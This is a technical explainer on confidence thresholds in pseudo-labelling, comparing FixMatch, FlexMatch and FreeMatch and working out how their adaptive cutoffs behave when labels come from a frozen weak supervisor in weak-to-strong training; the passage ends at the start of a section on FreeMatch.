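# Adaptive pseudo-label thresholds when the teacher does not improve with the student

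## Pseudo-labels, confidence cutoffs and who issues the labels

Pseudo-labelling trains a classifier on unlabelled examples. A model predicts a class for each example, and training treats that prediction, the pseudo-label, as the true label. The method is used mainly in semi-supervised learning, which combines a small set of labelled examples with a large set of unlabelled ones. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) calls it the backbone of many of the field's leading algorithms.

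The student is the model in training, and the teacher is whichever model issues the pseudo-labels. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, so most methods train only on those that the teacher predicts with high confidence, meaning a high probability for its top class. Some methods also move this cutoff during training according to how confident the model has become, which makes sense when the teacher and student are the same model. In weak-to-strong training, a small, fixed model labels the data and a larger model learns from those labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, proposed this as a way to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. A supervisor is a teacher that is weaker than the student and stays fixed while the student trains.

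### Labels from the model in training

Self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, predates deep learning, but *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) gave it the form that deep networks now use. The network labels each unlabelled image with the class it predicts as most probable, and the loss treats that label as true. The network recomputes these labels at every weight update. Lee used no confidence cutoff, but kept the weight on the pseudo-label loss at zero early in training and then raised it slowly, so that the network learned from the true labels before it began learning from its own. With 600 labelled images of handwritten digits, pseudo-labelling cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%.

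Training on pseudo-labels also made the network more confident. Lee found that the entropy of its predictions on the unlabelled images fell from 0.0349 to 0.0067. Entropy is high when a network spreads its probability over several classes and near zero when it puts almost all of it on one. Lee argues that training a network on its own top class is equivalent to minimising entropy directly. If so, part of the rise in confidence comes from the loss itself and would occur whether or not the labels were right, which matters for methods that use confidence as a measure of progress.

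Later versions of pseudo-labelling added the confidence cutoff. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) compared one such version with a network trained only on the labelled data, giving both the same large tuning budget. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with 4,000 labels, pseudo-labelling reduced the error from 20.26% to 17.78%, a modest gain for 41,000 extra images.

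### The FixMatch loss

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, kept the cutoff and added image distortion. On the same benchmark, again with 4,000 labels, their own rerun of plain pseudo-labelling had an error of 16.09%, and FixMatch had 4.26%. Its loss has a part for labelled images and a part for unlabelled ones:

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\; p_m(y \mid \alpha(x_b))\big)$$

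$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big)\; H\big(\hat q_b,\; p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

Training minimises $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$, where $\lambda_u$ is a fixed weight. Each step draws $B$ labelled images $x_b$ with true labels $p_b$, and $\mu B$ unlabelled images $u_b$. Usually $B = 64$ and $\mu = 7$, which gives 448 unlabelled images per step. Here $p_m(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $y$ for an image $x$, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network puts less probability on the target class. The function $\alpha$ distorts an image lightly and $\mathcal{A}$ distorts it heavily.

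The pseudo-label comes from the lightly distorted copy. The network's prediction on that copy is $q_b = p_m(y \mid \alpha(u_b))$, its confidence is $\max(q_b)$, and its top class $\hat q_b$ serves as the label. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so an image counts only if the confidence reaches the cutoff $\tau$. Sohn and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 on the smaller benchmarks and to 0.7 on the much larger ImageNet.

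Suppose the network gives a lightly shifted photograph a probability of 0.97 for "cat". The photograph passes the cutoff, so the network has to predict "cat" for a heavily distorted copy of it. If it gives that copy only 0.60, the loss on the copy is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If the initial confidence had been 0.90, the photograph would have missed the cutoff and added nothing to the loss. It might still pass thousands of steps later, because the network relabels it each time it comes up.

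FixMatch divides the unlabelled loss by the total number of unlabelled images in the batch, $\mu B$, rather than by the number that pass the cutoff. The loss is therefore small early in training, when few confidences reach 0.95, and grows as the network becomes more confident. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this is why FixMatch does not need to raise the loss weight slowly, as Lee did, and they call the effect a curriculum that comes "for free".

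The words "weak" and "strong" mean different things in FixMatch and in weak-to-strong training. In FixMatch, they describe how heavily the method distorts an image. Weak augmentation flips the image or shifts it by up to an eighth of its width, while strong augmentation changes colours and contrast, rotates the image and blanks out a patch. Both copies go through the same network. In weak-to-strong training, the words describe how capable each of two models is.

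### Purity, coverage and calibration

A higher cutoff leaves fewer labels but cleaner ones. Purity is the share of kept labels that are correct, and coverage is the share of all examples that the method keeps. Sohn and colleagues measured both at the end of training, on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels:

| Cutoff τ | Coverage | Purity | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.00% | 93.61% | 6.40% |
| 0.50 | 100.00% | 94.60% | 5.87% |
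| 0.75 | 99.82% | 94.65% | 5.09% |
| 0.90 | 99.21% | 96.15% | 4.90% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 96.53% | 4.84% |
| 0.97 | 96.35% | 97.70% | 5.00% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 97.94% | 5.05% |

(The paper gives impurity, which is 100% minus purity. It lists coverage as the "mask rate" and glosses this as the share masked out, but its formula counts the images that pass.)

Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. Low cutoffs do look worse, but between 0.95 and 0.99 the test errors differ by about 0.2 points on a single choice of labelled images. FixMatch's error varies by about 0.3 points from one such choice to another, so the table does not show that 0.95 is best. Each row also comes from a separately trained network, so purity rises partly because the cutoff selects better labels and partly because the network itself is better. A high cutoff appears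 to sacrifice little coverage only because coverage is measured at the end of training, when the network is confident about nearly every image. Most of the loss occurs early in training, when most images fail the cutoff.

How much purity a given cutoff buys depends on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated model as one for which

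$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence. The explainer *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with ten predictions, each made at a confidence of 0.7. If seven of them are right, the model is calibrated at that level; if only four are right, it is overconfident.

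If a model is perfectly calibrated, on average at least a share τ of the labels kept by a cutoff τ is correct, because every kept label has a confidence of at least τ. With FixMatch's network, a cutoff of 0.99 should therefore leave at most 1% of the kept labels wrong, but 2.06% were. Guo and colleagues found overconfidence to be common in the deep networks of their day, including a 110-layer image classifier whose average confidence was well above its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families are both highly accurate and well calibrated, so large networks are not always overconfident.

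### Confirmation bias

Learning from its own labels can make a model overconfident. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego et al., 2019) describes this confirmation bias, in which training on incorrect predictions raises the model's confidence in them and makes them harder to correct later. For example, a network without a cutoff might give a photograph of a wolf a probability of 0.55 for "dog". Training on "dog" might raise that probability to 0.70 at the next pass and eventually to 0.96, when even a cutoff of 0.95 would let the mistake through.

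The damage can be large. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, Arazo and colleagues got an error of 11.40% from plain pseudo-labelling. The error fell to 7.16% when they added mixup, which trains on blends of two images and of their labels and so keeps confidence down. With only 500 labels, the error was still 32.10% with mixup, so they also set a minimum number of images with true labels in every batch.

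A high cutoff helps limit confirmation bias but wastes images early in training. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets the cutoff for each class follow the model's learning status, an estimate of how well it has learned that class. Such a rule can also make sense when the teacher is a separate network from the student. In *μMatch* (2026), a method for electron-microscopy images, the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so after a short delay the teacher picks up whatever the student learns.

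### Labels from a frozen supervisor

In weak-to-strong training, the small model that supplies the labels is not updated as the larger model trains on them. Burns and colleagues first finetune a small pretrained model, continuing its training on one particular task with true labels. This model, the supervisor, then predicts labels for a held-out set of examples, and they finetune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those predictions. For comparison, they also finetune the same large pretrained model on true labels and treat its performance as a ceiling.

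Lang, Huang and Li (2025) follow the same steps in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using at most 20,000 examples per task, split in half. The supervisor trains on one half and labels the other, so it never labels an example whose answer it has seen. Its labels are probabilities rather than classes, so the student's training set contains up to 10,000 confidence values, all fixed before the student starts training.

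The student in this arrangement sees no true labels. FixMatch includes a labelled loss term, $\ell_s$, at every step, and Arazo and colleagues had to guarantee a minimum number of true labels per batch, but here nothing offsets the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues reason that a large pretrained model already represents the task well, so the supervisor only has to draw out what the student knows. But the student may instead learn to copy the supervisor, including its mistakes. This differs from confirmation bias because the wrong labels come from another model and do not become more confident as training goes on.

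*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) uses the same two-phase design in a theoretical analysis of linear regression. The student trains on a separate dataset labelled by a fixed teacher, and the paper uses the term "weak-to-strong generalisation" only when the student's final error is strictly below the teacher's.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues score the result by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

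$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student that does no better than its supervisor and 1 for a student that matches training on true labels. In one experiment by Lang and colleagues, GPT-2 supervised the far larger Qwen-14B on SciQ, a set of science questions that they had recast as judgments of whether an answer is correct. GPT-2 reached 64.70% accuracy and Qwen-14B reached 77.90%, compared with 93.40% when Qwen-14B was trained on true labels. The student gained 13.20 of a possible 28.70 points, a PGR of 0.46.

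PGR measures the share of a gap that the student recovers, so a more accurate student can have a lower PGR. With a better supervisor, at 83.80%, the same student reached 88.10%, but its PGR was slightly lower, at 0.45, because the gap had shrunk to 9.60 points. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, a student trained with one of the losses that Lang and colleagues tested reached 62.22%, compared with its supervisor's 64.91%, for a PGR of −0.11.

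Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the same set-up and score in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where AI agents searched for better training methods on a dataset of chat preferences. The best earlier method that people had tuned by hand reached a PGR of 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97. One of the earlier methods trained only on the weak labels that the supervisor gave with confidence, a cutoff carried over from semi-supervised learning.

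Burns and colleagues expected many semi-supervised methods to transfer to their setting, and their own auxiliary confidence loss, which reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, resembles an older semi-supervised technique. Transferring adaptive cutoffs is less simple. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) gives two conditions under which self-training can do as well as training on true labels throughout: the confident predictions are correct, and the updated model gradually becomes more confident about the remaining data. A frozen supervisor may meet the first condition but cannot meet the second, because an example it labelled with 0.62 confidence before training began will still be at 0.62 when the student has finished. This raises the question of how a rule designed to follow the learner's confidence behaves when the confidence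 comes from another model that has stopped learning.

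## Learning status: how a cutoff follows the model being trained

An adaptive method estimates the learning status of a class, or of the whole task, from the model's own predictions on unlabelled data. It updates this estimate throughout training and uses it to set the cutoff, which is lower for classes the model seems to have learned less well. FlexMatch estimates learning status by counting confident predictions, while FreeMatch averages the model's predicted probabilities. Both assume that the model being trained produces its own pseudo-labels.

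### FlexMatch's count of confident predictions

Zhang and colleagues begin with a rule that they consider ideal but cannot use:

$$\mathcal{T}_t(c) = a_t(c)\cdot\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is a base cutoff, usually 0.95, $a_t(c)$ is the model's accuracy on class $c$ at training step $t$, and $\mathcal{T}_t(c)$ is the cutoff for that class. A class with 60% accuracy gets a cutoff of 0.57. The rule lets through more labels for hard classes, even though those labels are the least reliable, because a single fixed cutoff favors easy classes. Predictions for an easy class pass a fixed cutoff early, so that class collects most of the pseudo-labels and becomes easier still, while a hard class barely contributes to the loss.

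Measuring accuracy takes labelled examples that the model has not trained on, and a task with four labels per class has none to spare. It would also slow training down, because the cutoffs need a new measurement at every step. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace accuracy with a count:

$$\sigma_t(c) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\max p_t(y \mid u_n) > \tau\big)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big(\arg\max p_t(y \mid u_n) = c\big)$$

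The sum runs over all $N$ unlabelled examples $u_n$, and $p_t(y \mid u_n)$ is the model's prediction for one of them at step $t$. So $\sigma_t(c)$ is the number of examples the model assigns to class $c$ with a confidence above the base cutoff. Zhang and colleagues' key assumption is that, when $\tau$ is high, having few such examples in a class means the model has not learned that class well.

Dividing each count by the largest one gives a learning status between 0 and 1:

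$$\beta_t(c) = \frac{\sigma_t(c)}{\max_{c'} \sigma_t(c')}$$

The class with the most confident predictions has a status of 1 and gets the full base cutoff. This causes trouble early in training, when the model may assign nearly everything to one class simply because of its random starting weights. That class would get the full cutoff at once, even if its count were tiny. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a warm-up, which puts the number of examples not yet counted for any class into the denominator:

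$$\beta_t(c) = \frac{\sigma_t(c)}{\max\big\{\max_{c'} \sigma_t(c'),\; N - \sum_{c'} \sigma_t(c')\big\}}$$

As long as the uncounted examples outnumber the largest class, every status stays low, and all the cutoffs start from zero. In the paper's tests, this warm-up improved accuracy by about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 1 point on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes.

The last step passes the status through a convex function:

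$$\mathcal{T}_t(c) = \frac{\beta_t(c)}{2-\beta_t(c)}\cdot\tau$$

The function runs from 0 to 1, like the status, but its slope rises from 0.5 at the bottom to 2 at the top. The cutoff therefore moves slowly while the counts are low and unstable, and responds more strongly once the model has nearly learned the class. This function did better than a straight line or a concave curve on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels.

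In practice, FlexMatch stores the class that the model last predicted for each example with a confidence above $\tau$, rather than running the model on all $N$ examples at every step. If the confidence later drops, the stored class stays until another confident prediction overwrites it. The total number of examples with a stored class therefore never falls, although one class can lose examples to another. The count is slightly outdated because it includes some predictions that the model would no longer make with confidence.

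### A worked example with three classes

Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled examples in three classes of equal size, and the base cutoff is 0.95. Early in training, the model makes 300 confident predictions for class A, 150 for B and 50 for C. The remaining 500 examples are uncounted. Because this is more than the 300 counted for class A, the warm-up applies and the denominator is 500. Later, the counts are 330, 320 and 300, which leaves 50 examples uncounted, so the denominator is the largest class count, 330.

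| Stage | Class | Confident predictions | Status β | β/(2−β) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A | 300 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Early | B | 150 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Early | C | 50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Later | A | 330 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Later | B | 320 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Later | C | 300 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

With three classes, the top probability is always at least 1/3, so any cutoff below 1/3 admits every example. Early on, the model therefore trains on every example it assigns to B or C, and leaves out only those it assigns to A with confidence below 0.41. Without the warm-up, the cutoff for A would already be 0.95. The cutoffs for B and C would be 0.32 and 0.09, which would still admit every example assigned to those classes.

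By the later stage, all three cutoffs filter out doubtful labels. They rose only because the model made more confident predictions. If the counts had stayed at 300, 150 and 50, the cutoffs would have stayed at 0.41, 0.17 and 0.05.

### FreeMatch's running averages

After the warm-up, FlexMatch always gives its leading class the full base cutoff, however confident the model is overall. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, let the base cutoff move too. They replace it with a running average of the model's confidence:

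$$\tau_t = \lambda\,\tau_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,m_t, \qquad \tau_0 = \frac{1}{C}$$

Here $m_t$ is the model's average confidence on the unlabelled images in the current batch. $C$ is the number of classes, and $\lambda$ is a constant just below 1 that controls how slowly the average moves. A second running average tracks how much probability the model gives to each class:

$$r_t(c) = \lambda\,r_{t-1}(c) + (1-\lambda)\,v_t(c), \qquad r_0(c) = \frac{1}{C}$$

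Here $v_t(c)$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $c$ in the same batch. The cutoff for a class combines the two running averages:

$$\tau_t(c) = \tau_t\cdot\frac{r_t(c)}{\max_{c'} r_t(c')}$$

Every cutoff starts at $1/C$, which admits every prediction. Suppose that, with three classes, the average confidence has reached 0.55 and the average class probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The cutoffs are then 0.55, 0.33 and 0.22, and again only the leading class loses any labels. If the average confidence later reaches 0.90 and the average class probabilities even out to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the cutoffs rise to 0.90, about 0.83 and about 0.78. Unlike FlexMatch's count, both averages include unconfident predictions. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) still gives FreeMatch's rule in this form.

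Wang and colleagues compared several cutoff rules on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels:

| Cutoff rule | Test error |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 (FixMatch) | 7.47% |
| Average confidence, same cutoff for all classes | 6.06% |
| 0.95, scaled by average class probability | 5.13% |
| 0.95, scaled by count (FlexMatch) | 4.97% |
| Average confidence, scaled by average class probability (FreeMatch) | 4.92% |
| Average confidence, scaled by FlexMatch's count | 8.40% |

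Most of the gain comes from treating classes differently. The difference between FlexMatch and FreeMatch is within the variation between runs. The combination in the last row did worse than a fixed cutoff and varied widely between runs, possibly because FlexMatch's count is supposed to be informative only when the base cutoff is high, and the average used here starts low, at 0.10.

### FlexMatch's results

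Zhang and colleagues compared FlexMatch with FixMatch using the same networks and training settings, with three runs of about a million steps for each task. FlexMatch's gains were largest where labels were scarce. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels (four per class), the error was 39.94% for FlexMatch and 46.42% for FixMatch. With 10,000 labels, it was 21.90% for FlexMatch and 22.20% for FixMatch. On CIFAR-10, FlexMatch had a clear advantage with 40 labels but was slightly worse with 250, at 4.98% against 4.86%.

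FlexMatch also learned faster than FixMatch, which is one aim of an adaptive cutoff. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, it passed FixMatch's final result after 50,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy after 200,000 steps was 94.29%, while FixMatch was at 56.35% and had not yet properly learned roughly half of the classes.

These errors are the lowest each run reached at any checkpoint. The choice of checkpoint matters because FlexMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-100 began to fall after 800,000 steps, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They argue that using the last checkpoints would penalise a method that learns quickly, but they also report the median error over the last 20. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, FlexMatch still had the lower median error, at 5.19% against 7.99%.

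Wang and colleagues found that the method took 0.6 seconds per step on ImageNet, compared with 0.4 for both FixMatch and FreeMatch, because maintaining the marks takes time. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe it as adding almost no overhead.

FreeMatch's advantage over FlexMatch is clearest with very few labels. On STL-10, a benchmark whose unlabelled images include kinds of object missing from the labelled set, FreeMatch had an error of 15.56% with 40 labels, compared with 29.15% for FlexMatch. Part of that gain may come from a separate loss term in FreeMatch that encourages varied predictions. Both methods now serve mainly as starting points for other methods. For example, *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) treats them as base methods to which its selection procedure can be added.

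### Four premises

*When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) observes that confidence cutoffs work in practice but have only a heuristic justification. For cutoffs that follow learning status, the argument needs four premises:

1. The model whose confidence sets the cutoff is the model being trained.
2. Its rising confidence reflects rising accuracy.
3. It issues the labels anew as it improves.
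4. The classes are about equally common.

If all four hold, a rising count for a class means the model is getting better at that class. Raising the cutoff then discards few labels, and the mistakes that a low cutoff let through earlier can still be corrected. Zhang and colleagues state the premise about class sizes explicitly, and Wang and colleagues say that confidence can measure learning in a "well-calibrated model". The other two premises are part of how FixMatch works, so neither group had to defend them.

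### Is the model scored the model being trained?

In FlexMatch and FreeMatch it is, because a single network issues the labels and learns from them. A borderline case is the method that Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, introduced, where the teacher is a running average of the student. If $\theta_t$ are the student's weights at step $t$, the teacher's weights are

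$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

Tarvainen and Valpola set $\alpha$ to 0.99 early in training and to 0.999 afterwards, so the teacher averages over roughly the last 100 versions of the student at first and the last 1,000 later. They reason that the student improves quickly early on, so old weights should soon drop out of the average, and that a longer average helps once progress slows. Their method has no confidence cutoff, but many later methods apply one to this kind of teacher. Such a cutoff follows the student with a delay that is short compared with a run of a million steps.

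The averaged teacher is also better than the student for most of training. With 250 labels from SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, Mean Teacher had an error of 4.35%, compared with 9.69% for a network that acted as its own teacher. Tarvainen and Valpola describe a feedback cycle in which the teacher's targets improve the student and the student improves the teacher through the average. Without the cycle, learning was slower and overfitting began earlier. The network that acted as its own teacher still learned from its own current predictions, so the result does not show what happens when a teacher stops changing.

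*JointMatch* (Zou and Caragea, 2023) trains two text classifiers with different starting weights, and each labels data for the other. When one network learns from the other's labels, the cutoff depends on the other network's learning status rather than its own. One network's status is still a reasonable guide to the other's, because both train at the same time on the same data. They become so similar that *JointMatch* gives extra weight to the examples on which they disagree, to keep them different.

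These cases suggest that the teacher and student need not be the same network, as long as the teacher improves when the student does.

### Does rising confidence reflect rising accuracy?

Wang and colleagues motivate FreeMatch with a simple model that shows how the two can come apart. Each example is a point $x$ on a line, and the two equally common classes are normally distributed around different centres. The classifier gives the upper class a probability of

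$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the two centres. The parameter $k$ (β in the paper) represents the model's learning status, and they expect it to grow during training. An example passes the cutoff $\tau$ if its distance from the midpoint is more than $\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$.

Suppose the centres are at −1 and +1, both standard deviations are 1, and the cutoff is fixed at 0.95:

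| k | Distance needed | Coverage | Purity | Accuracy on all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 2.6% | 99.8% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 1.47 | 32.5% | 97.9% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 64.5% | 93.6% | 84.1% |

As $k$ grows, more labels pass and more of them are wrong, which is why Wang and colleagues want the cutoff to rise with confidence. But the accuracy never changes, because the classifier has the best possible boundary from the start and a larger $k$ only makes it more certain of the same predictions. With these numbers it is perfectly calibrated at $k = 2$ and overconfident at $k = 4$, yet an adaptive rule would treat both increases as progress. The model therefore supports raising the cutoff, but assumes that confidence measures learning.

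Lee's argument gives reason to doubt this assumption in real networks, since training on pseudo-labels raises confidence whether or not the labels are right. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results for Semi-Supervised 3D Medical Image Segmentation?* (2026) adds that confidence alone is not enough to detect when a model is reinforcing its own mistakes in this way. *CalibrateMix* (2025) notes that FlexMatch has no explicit mechanism to keep its model calibrated.

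Wang and colleagues found signs of the problem in a FlexMatch model trained on STL-10 with 40 labels. Two classes had the full cutoff of 0.95, as if the model had learned them well, but their images were widely scattered in its internal representation and mixed with those of other classes. The count had gone up even though the model could not separate these classes properly.

*On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning* (2022) offers more favourable evidence. It varied the settings of FixMatch and another method, PAWS, and found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The trend was noisy because the settings changed other things as well. The paper also compared finished models, whereas a learning-status rule depends on confidence tracking accuracy during a single run.

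Even good calibration may not be enough for an adaptive cutoff to work well. *CW-BASS v2* (Tarubinga, 2026) studied segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. The teacher was a running average of a student built on DINOv2, a large image model pretrained without labels. On the Pascal VOC benchmark, 98% of this teacher's pixel confidences were at least 0.95, compared with 53% for an older type of network. The DINOv2 teacher was also better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.007 against 0.024. But its confidences varied too little for an adaptive cutoff to make much use of them.

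Tarubinga's adaptive cutoff stayed between 0.300 and 0.331 and let through nearly every pixel. A version with a minimum tied to the average confidence scored 82.32 on the benchmark's measure of overlap with the true regions, while a fixed cutoff of 0.95 scored 87.40. Tarubinga did not run FlexMatch's or FreeMatch's own code, and FreeMatch's cutoff would have risen with the average confidence. The result is strong evidence against the rules tested and a reason for caution about others that depend on differences in confidence.

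Threshold methods of 2026 tend to check confidence against true labels. *ThreshGuide* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff for each organ in a CT scan from the teacher's measured correctness on labelled scans, which is close to FlexMatch's ideal rule. Tarubinga's method measures how often confident predictions are right on labelled images held out of training, and chooses a strict or an adaptive cutoff accordingly. Holding images out matters because, on the ADE20K benchmark, confident predictions were 98.4% correct on pixels used for training but only 89.3% correct on held-out ones. ThreshGuide uses labelled scans that the student also trains on, so its estimates may be too high for the same reason.

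### Does the model issue new labels as it improves?

FixMatch and its successors relabel each image often. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and each step uses 448 unlabelled ones, so an image gets a new label about every 112 steps, or about 9,000 times in a run of a million steps. This makes very low early cutoffs easier to justify. In the three-class example, the model starts by training on every label it gives to B and C, including the bad guesses, but it can replace a bad guess at the next pass.

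*Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) gives some support for changing labels during training. Its teacher keeps updating as the student learns, so the labels keep changing and the student's agreement with them stays low. The paper argues that this stops both networks from settling too early on the same mistakes.

But new labels do not always undo the damage from old ones. *MTSSL* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the cutoff by gradient descent during training. Starting it at 0.3 instead of 0.6 led to more wrong predictions early on, and the problem was worse after 400,000 and 800,000 steps. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise suggests that most overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels may happen early, when wrong labels are most common. It also reports that the accuracy of the final pseudo-labels falls sharply as true labels become scarcer, which is a problem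 for adaptive cutoffs because they help most when labels are scarce.

FlexMatch did slightly better when Zhang and colleagues stopped its cutoffs from falling below 0.5, but they left this limit out of the method to avoid adding another setting. A high cutoff, however, can remove all the uncertain predictions. To avoid this in one of the two electron-microscopy datasets that *μMatch* tested, the cutoff had to be lower, at least early in training. On the other dataset the choice made little difference, and a fixed cutoff of 0.9 did best.

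The exact path of the cutoff may matter less than these examples suggest. In the MTSSL experiments, runs with very different cutoffs often had almost identical accuracy curves. But on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, Wang and colleagues found that lowering FlexMatch's base cutoff from 0.95 to 0.25 raised the error from 4.97% to 18.84%.

### Are the classes about equally common?

FlexMatch's count depends on how many examples a class has as well as how well the model has learned it. Suppose the 1,000 examples were split into classes of 600, 300 and 100, and the model predicted all of them correctly and confidently. The cutoffs would be 0.95, 0.32 and 0.09, and the two lower ones would admit every prediction of the smaller classes even though the model had learned them perfectly. FreeMatch has a similar weakness, because the average probability of a rare class stays low however accurately the model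 predicts it.

Zhang and colleagues use learning status to explain why FlexMatch did worse than FixMatch on SVHN, where some digits are more common than others. With 40 labels, FlexMatch's error was 8.19%, compared with 3.81% for FixMatch. With 1,000 labels the gap was wider, at 6.72% against 1.96%. They say the reason is "probably" that the rarer digits never reached a status near 1, so their cutoffs stayed low and let in wrong labels throughout training. They also suggest that SVHN is easy enough for a model to become confident quickly, so a fixed high cutoff does FixMatch little harm.

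Other results suggest that class imbalance is an incomplete explanation. Zhang and colleagues also added their adaptive cutoffs to UDA, a method similar to FixMatch, with a base cutoff of 0.8. Although the digits were just as unevenly distributed in these runs, the change reduced the error on SVHN from 5.12% to 3.42% with 40 labels and raised it only from 1.89% to 2.02% with 1,000 labels.

Wang and colleagues tested much stronger imbalance on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the most common class in CIFAR-10 had 150 times as many images as the rarest, FlexMatch had an error of 29.5% and FixMatch had 31.2%. FlexMatch also had a lower error in two of the other three settings, and its error was 0.2 points higher in the last.

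Low cutoffs early in training may be part of what hurt FlexMatch on SVHN. Wang and colleagues found that low early cutoffs made it harder for the model to group the unlabelled images in this dataset. For SVHN alone, they first trained FreeMatch briefly on the true labels and then kept its cutoffs between 0.90 and 0.95. With 40 labels, the error was 1.97%. But those limits raise the cutoffs for rare classes as well as the early cutoffs, so the result does not show which of these had been too low in FlexMatch. The limits also leave the cutoffs little room to follow the model's learning status.

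## What the same rules compute when the supervisor is frozen

A frozen supervisor scores every example once, before the student starts training. FlexMatch and FreeMatch can still run on those stored scores, and their formulas are simple enough to work out the cutoffs by hand. FlexMatch's cutoffs become constants, while FreeMatch's still rise along a path fixed before training begins.

### FlexMatch's cutoffs become constants

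FlexMatch's cutoffs depend on how many confident predictions the teacher makes for each class. If the scores never change, these counts never change either. The status $\beta(c)$ then stays the same throughout training, and so does the cutoff:

$$\mathcal{T}_t(c) = \frac{\beta(c)}{2-\beta(c)}\cdot\tau \quad \text{at every step } t$$

If the early counts in the three-class example (300, 150 and 50 out of 1,000) come from a frozen supervisor, the 500 uncounted examples always outnumber the largest class, so the warm-up phase never ends and the cutoffs stay at 0.41, 0.17 and 0.05. Throughout the run, the student therefore trains on every label for B and C and nearly every label for A.

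Zhang and colleagues meant such low cutoffs to be temporary and expected them all to approach $\tau$ once the model had learned every class. The warm-up is meant to guard against an unstable early stage. A frozen supervisor has no such stage, and its counts will never grow enough to end the warm-up.

With two classes, the rule may remove no labels. Burns and colleagues turn all 22 of their language datasets into two-class problems, where no confidence can be below 0.5. If the base cutoff is 0.95, a class needs a status above 0.69 before its cutoff exceeds 0.5 and starts to remove labels. A weak supervisor can easily fall short of that. On SciQ, for example, the GPT-2 supervisor that Lang and colleagues used was right 64.70% of the time. If it were well calibrated, its average confidence would also be about 0.65. At most a third of its predictions could then be above 0.95, because the rest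 are all at least 0.5. Even if all the confident predictions fell in one class, that class would have a status of about 0.49 and a cutoff of about 0.30, so all of GPT-2's labels would pass.

When the supervisor is frozen, how strictly the rule filters depends on how confident the supervisor was when its own training stopped. If two supervisors were equally accurate but one was overconfident, that one would get higher cutoffs, although its labels would be no better. A supervisor with the later counts from the example (330, 320 and 300) would get cutoffs of 0.95, 0.89 and 0.79 before the student had learned anything from the labels.

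The one exception in practice is the first pass through the data, when the cutoffs rise because FlexMatch starts with no stored classes and fills them in as training reaches each example. Halfway through that pass, it has counted about 150 examples for class A and left 750 uncounted, which gives A a cutoff of 0.11. The cutoff reaches 0.41 at the end of the pass and stays there. This rise measures only how much of the dataset training has visited.

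A frozen image teacher could produce another false signal if it rescored a freshly distorted copy of each image at every visit. An image with confidence near 0.95 would pass on some visits and fail on others. Because FlexMatch keeps a stored class until another confident prediction replaces it, the total count would gradually rise even though no model was learning. Weak-to-strong training avoids this when it stores each score once.

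### FreeMatch's cutoff rises to a constant

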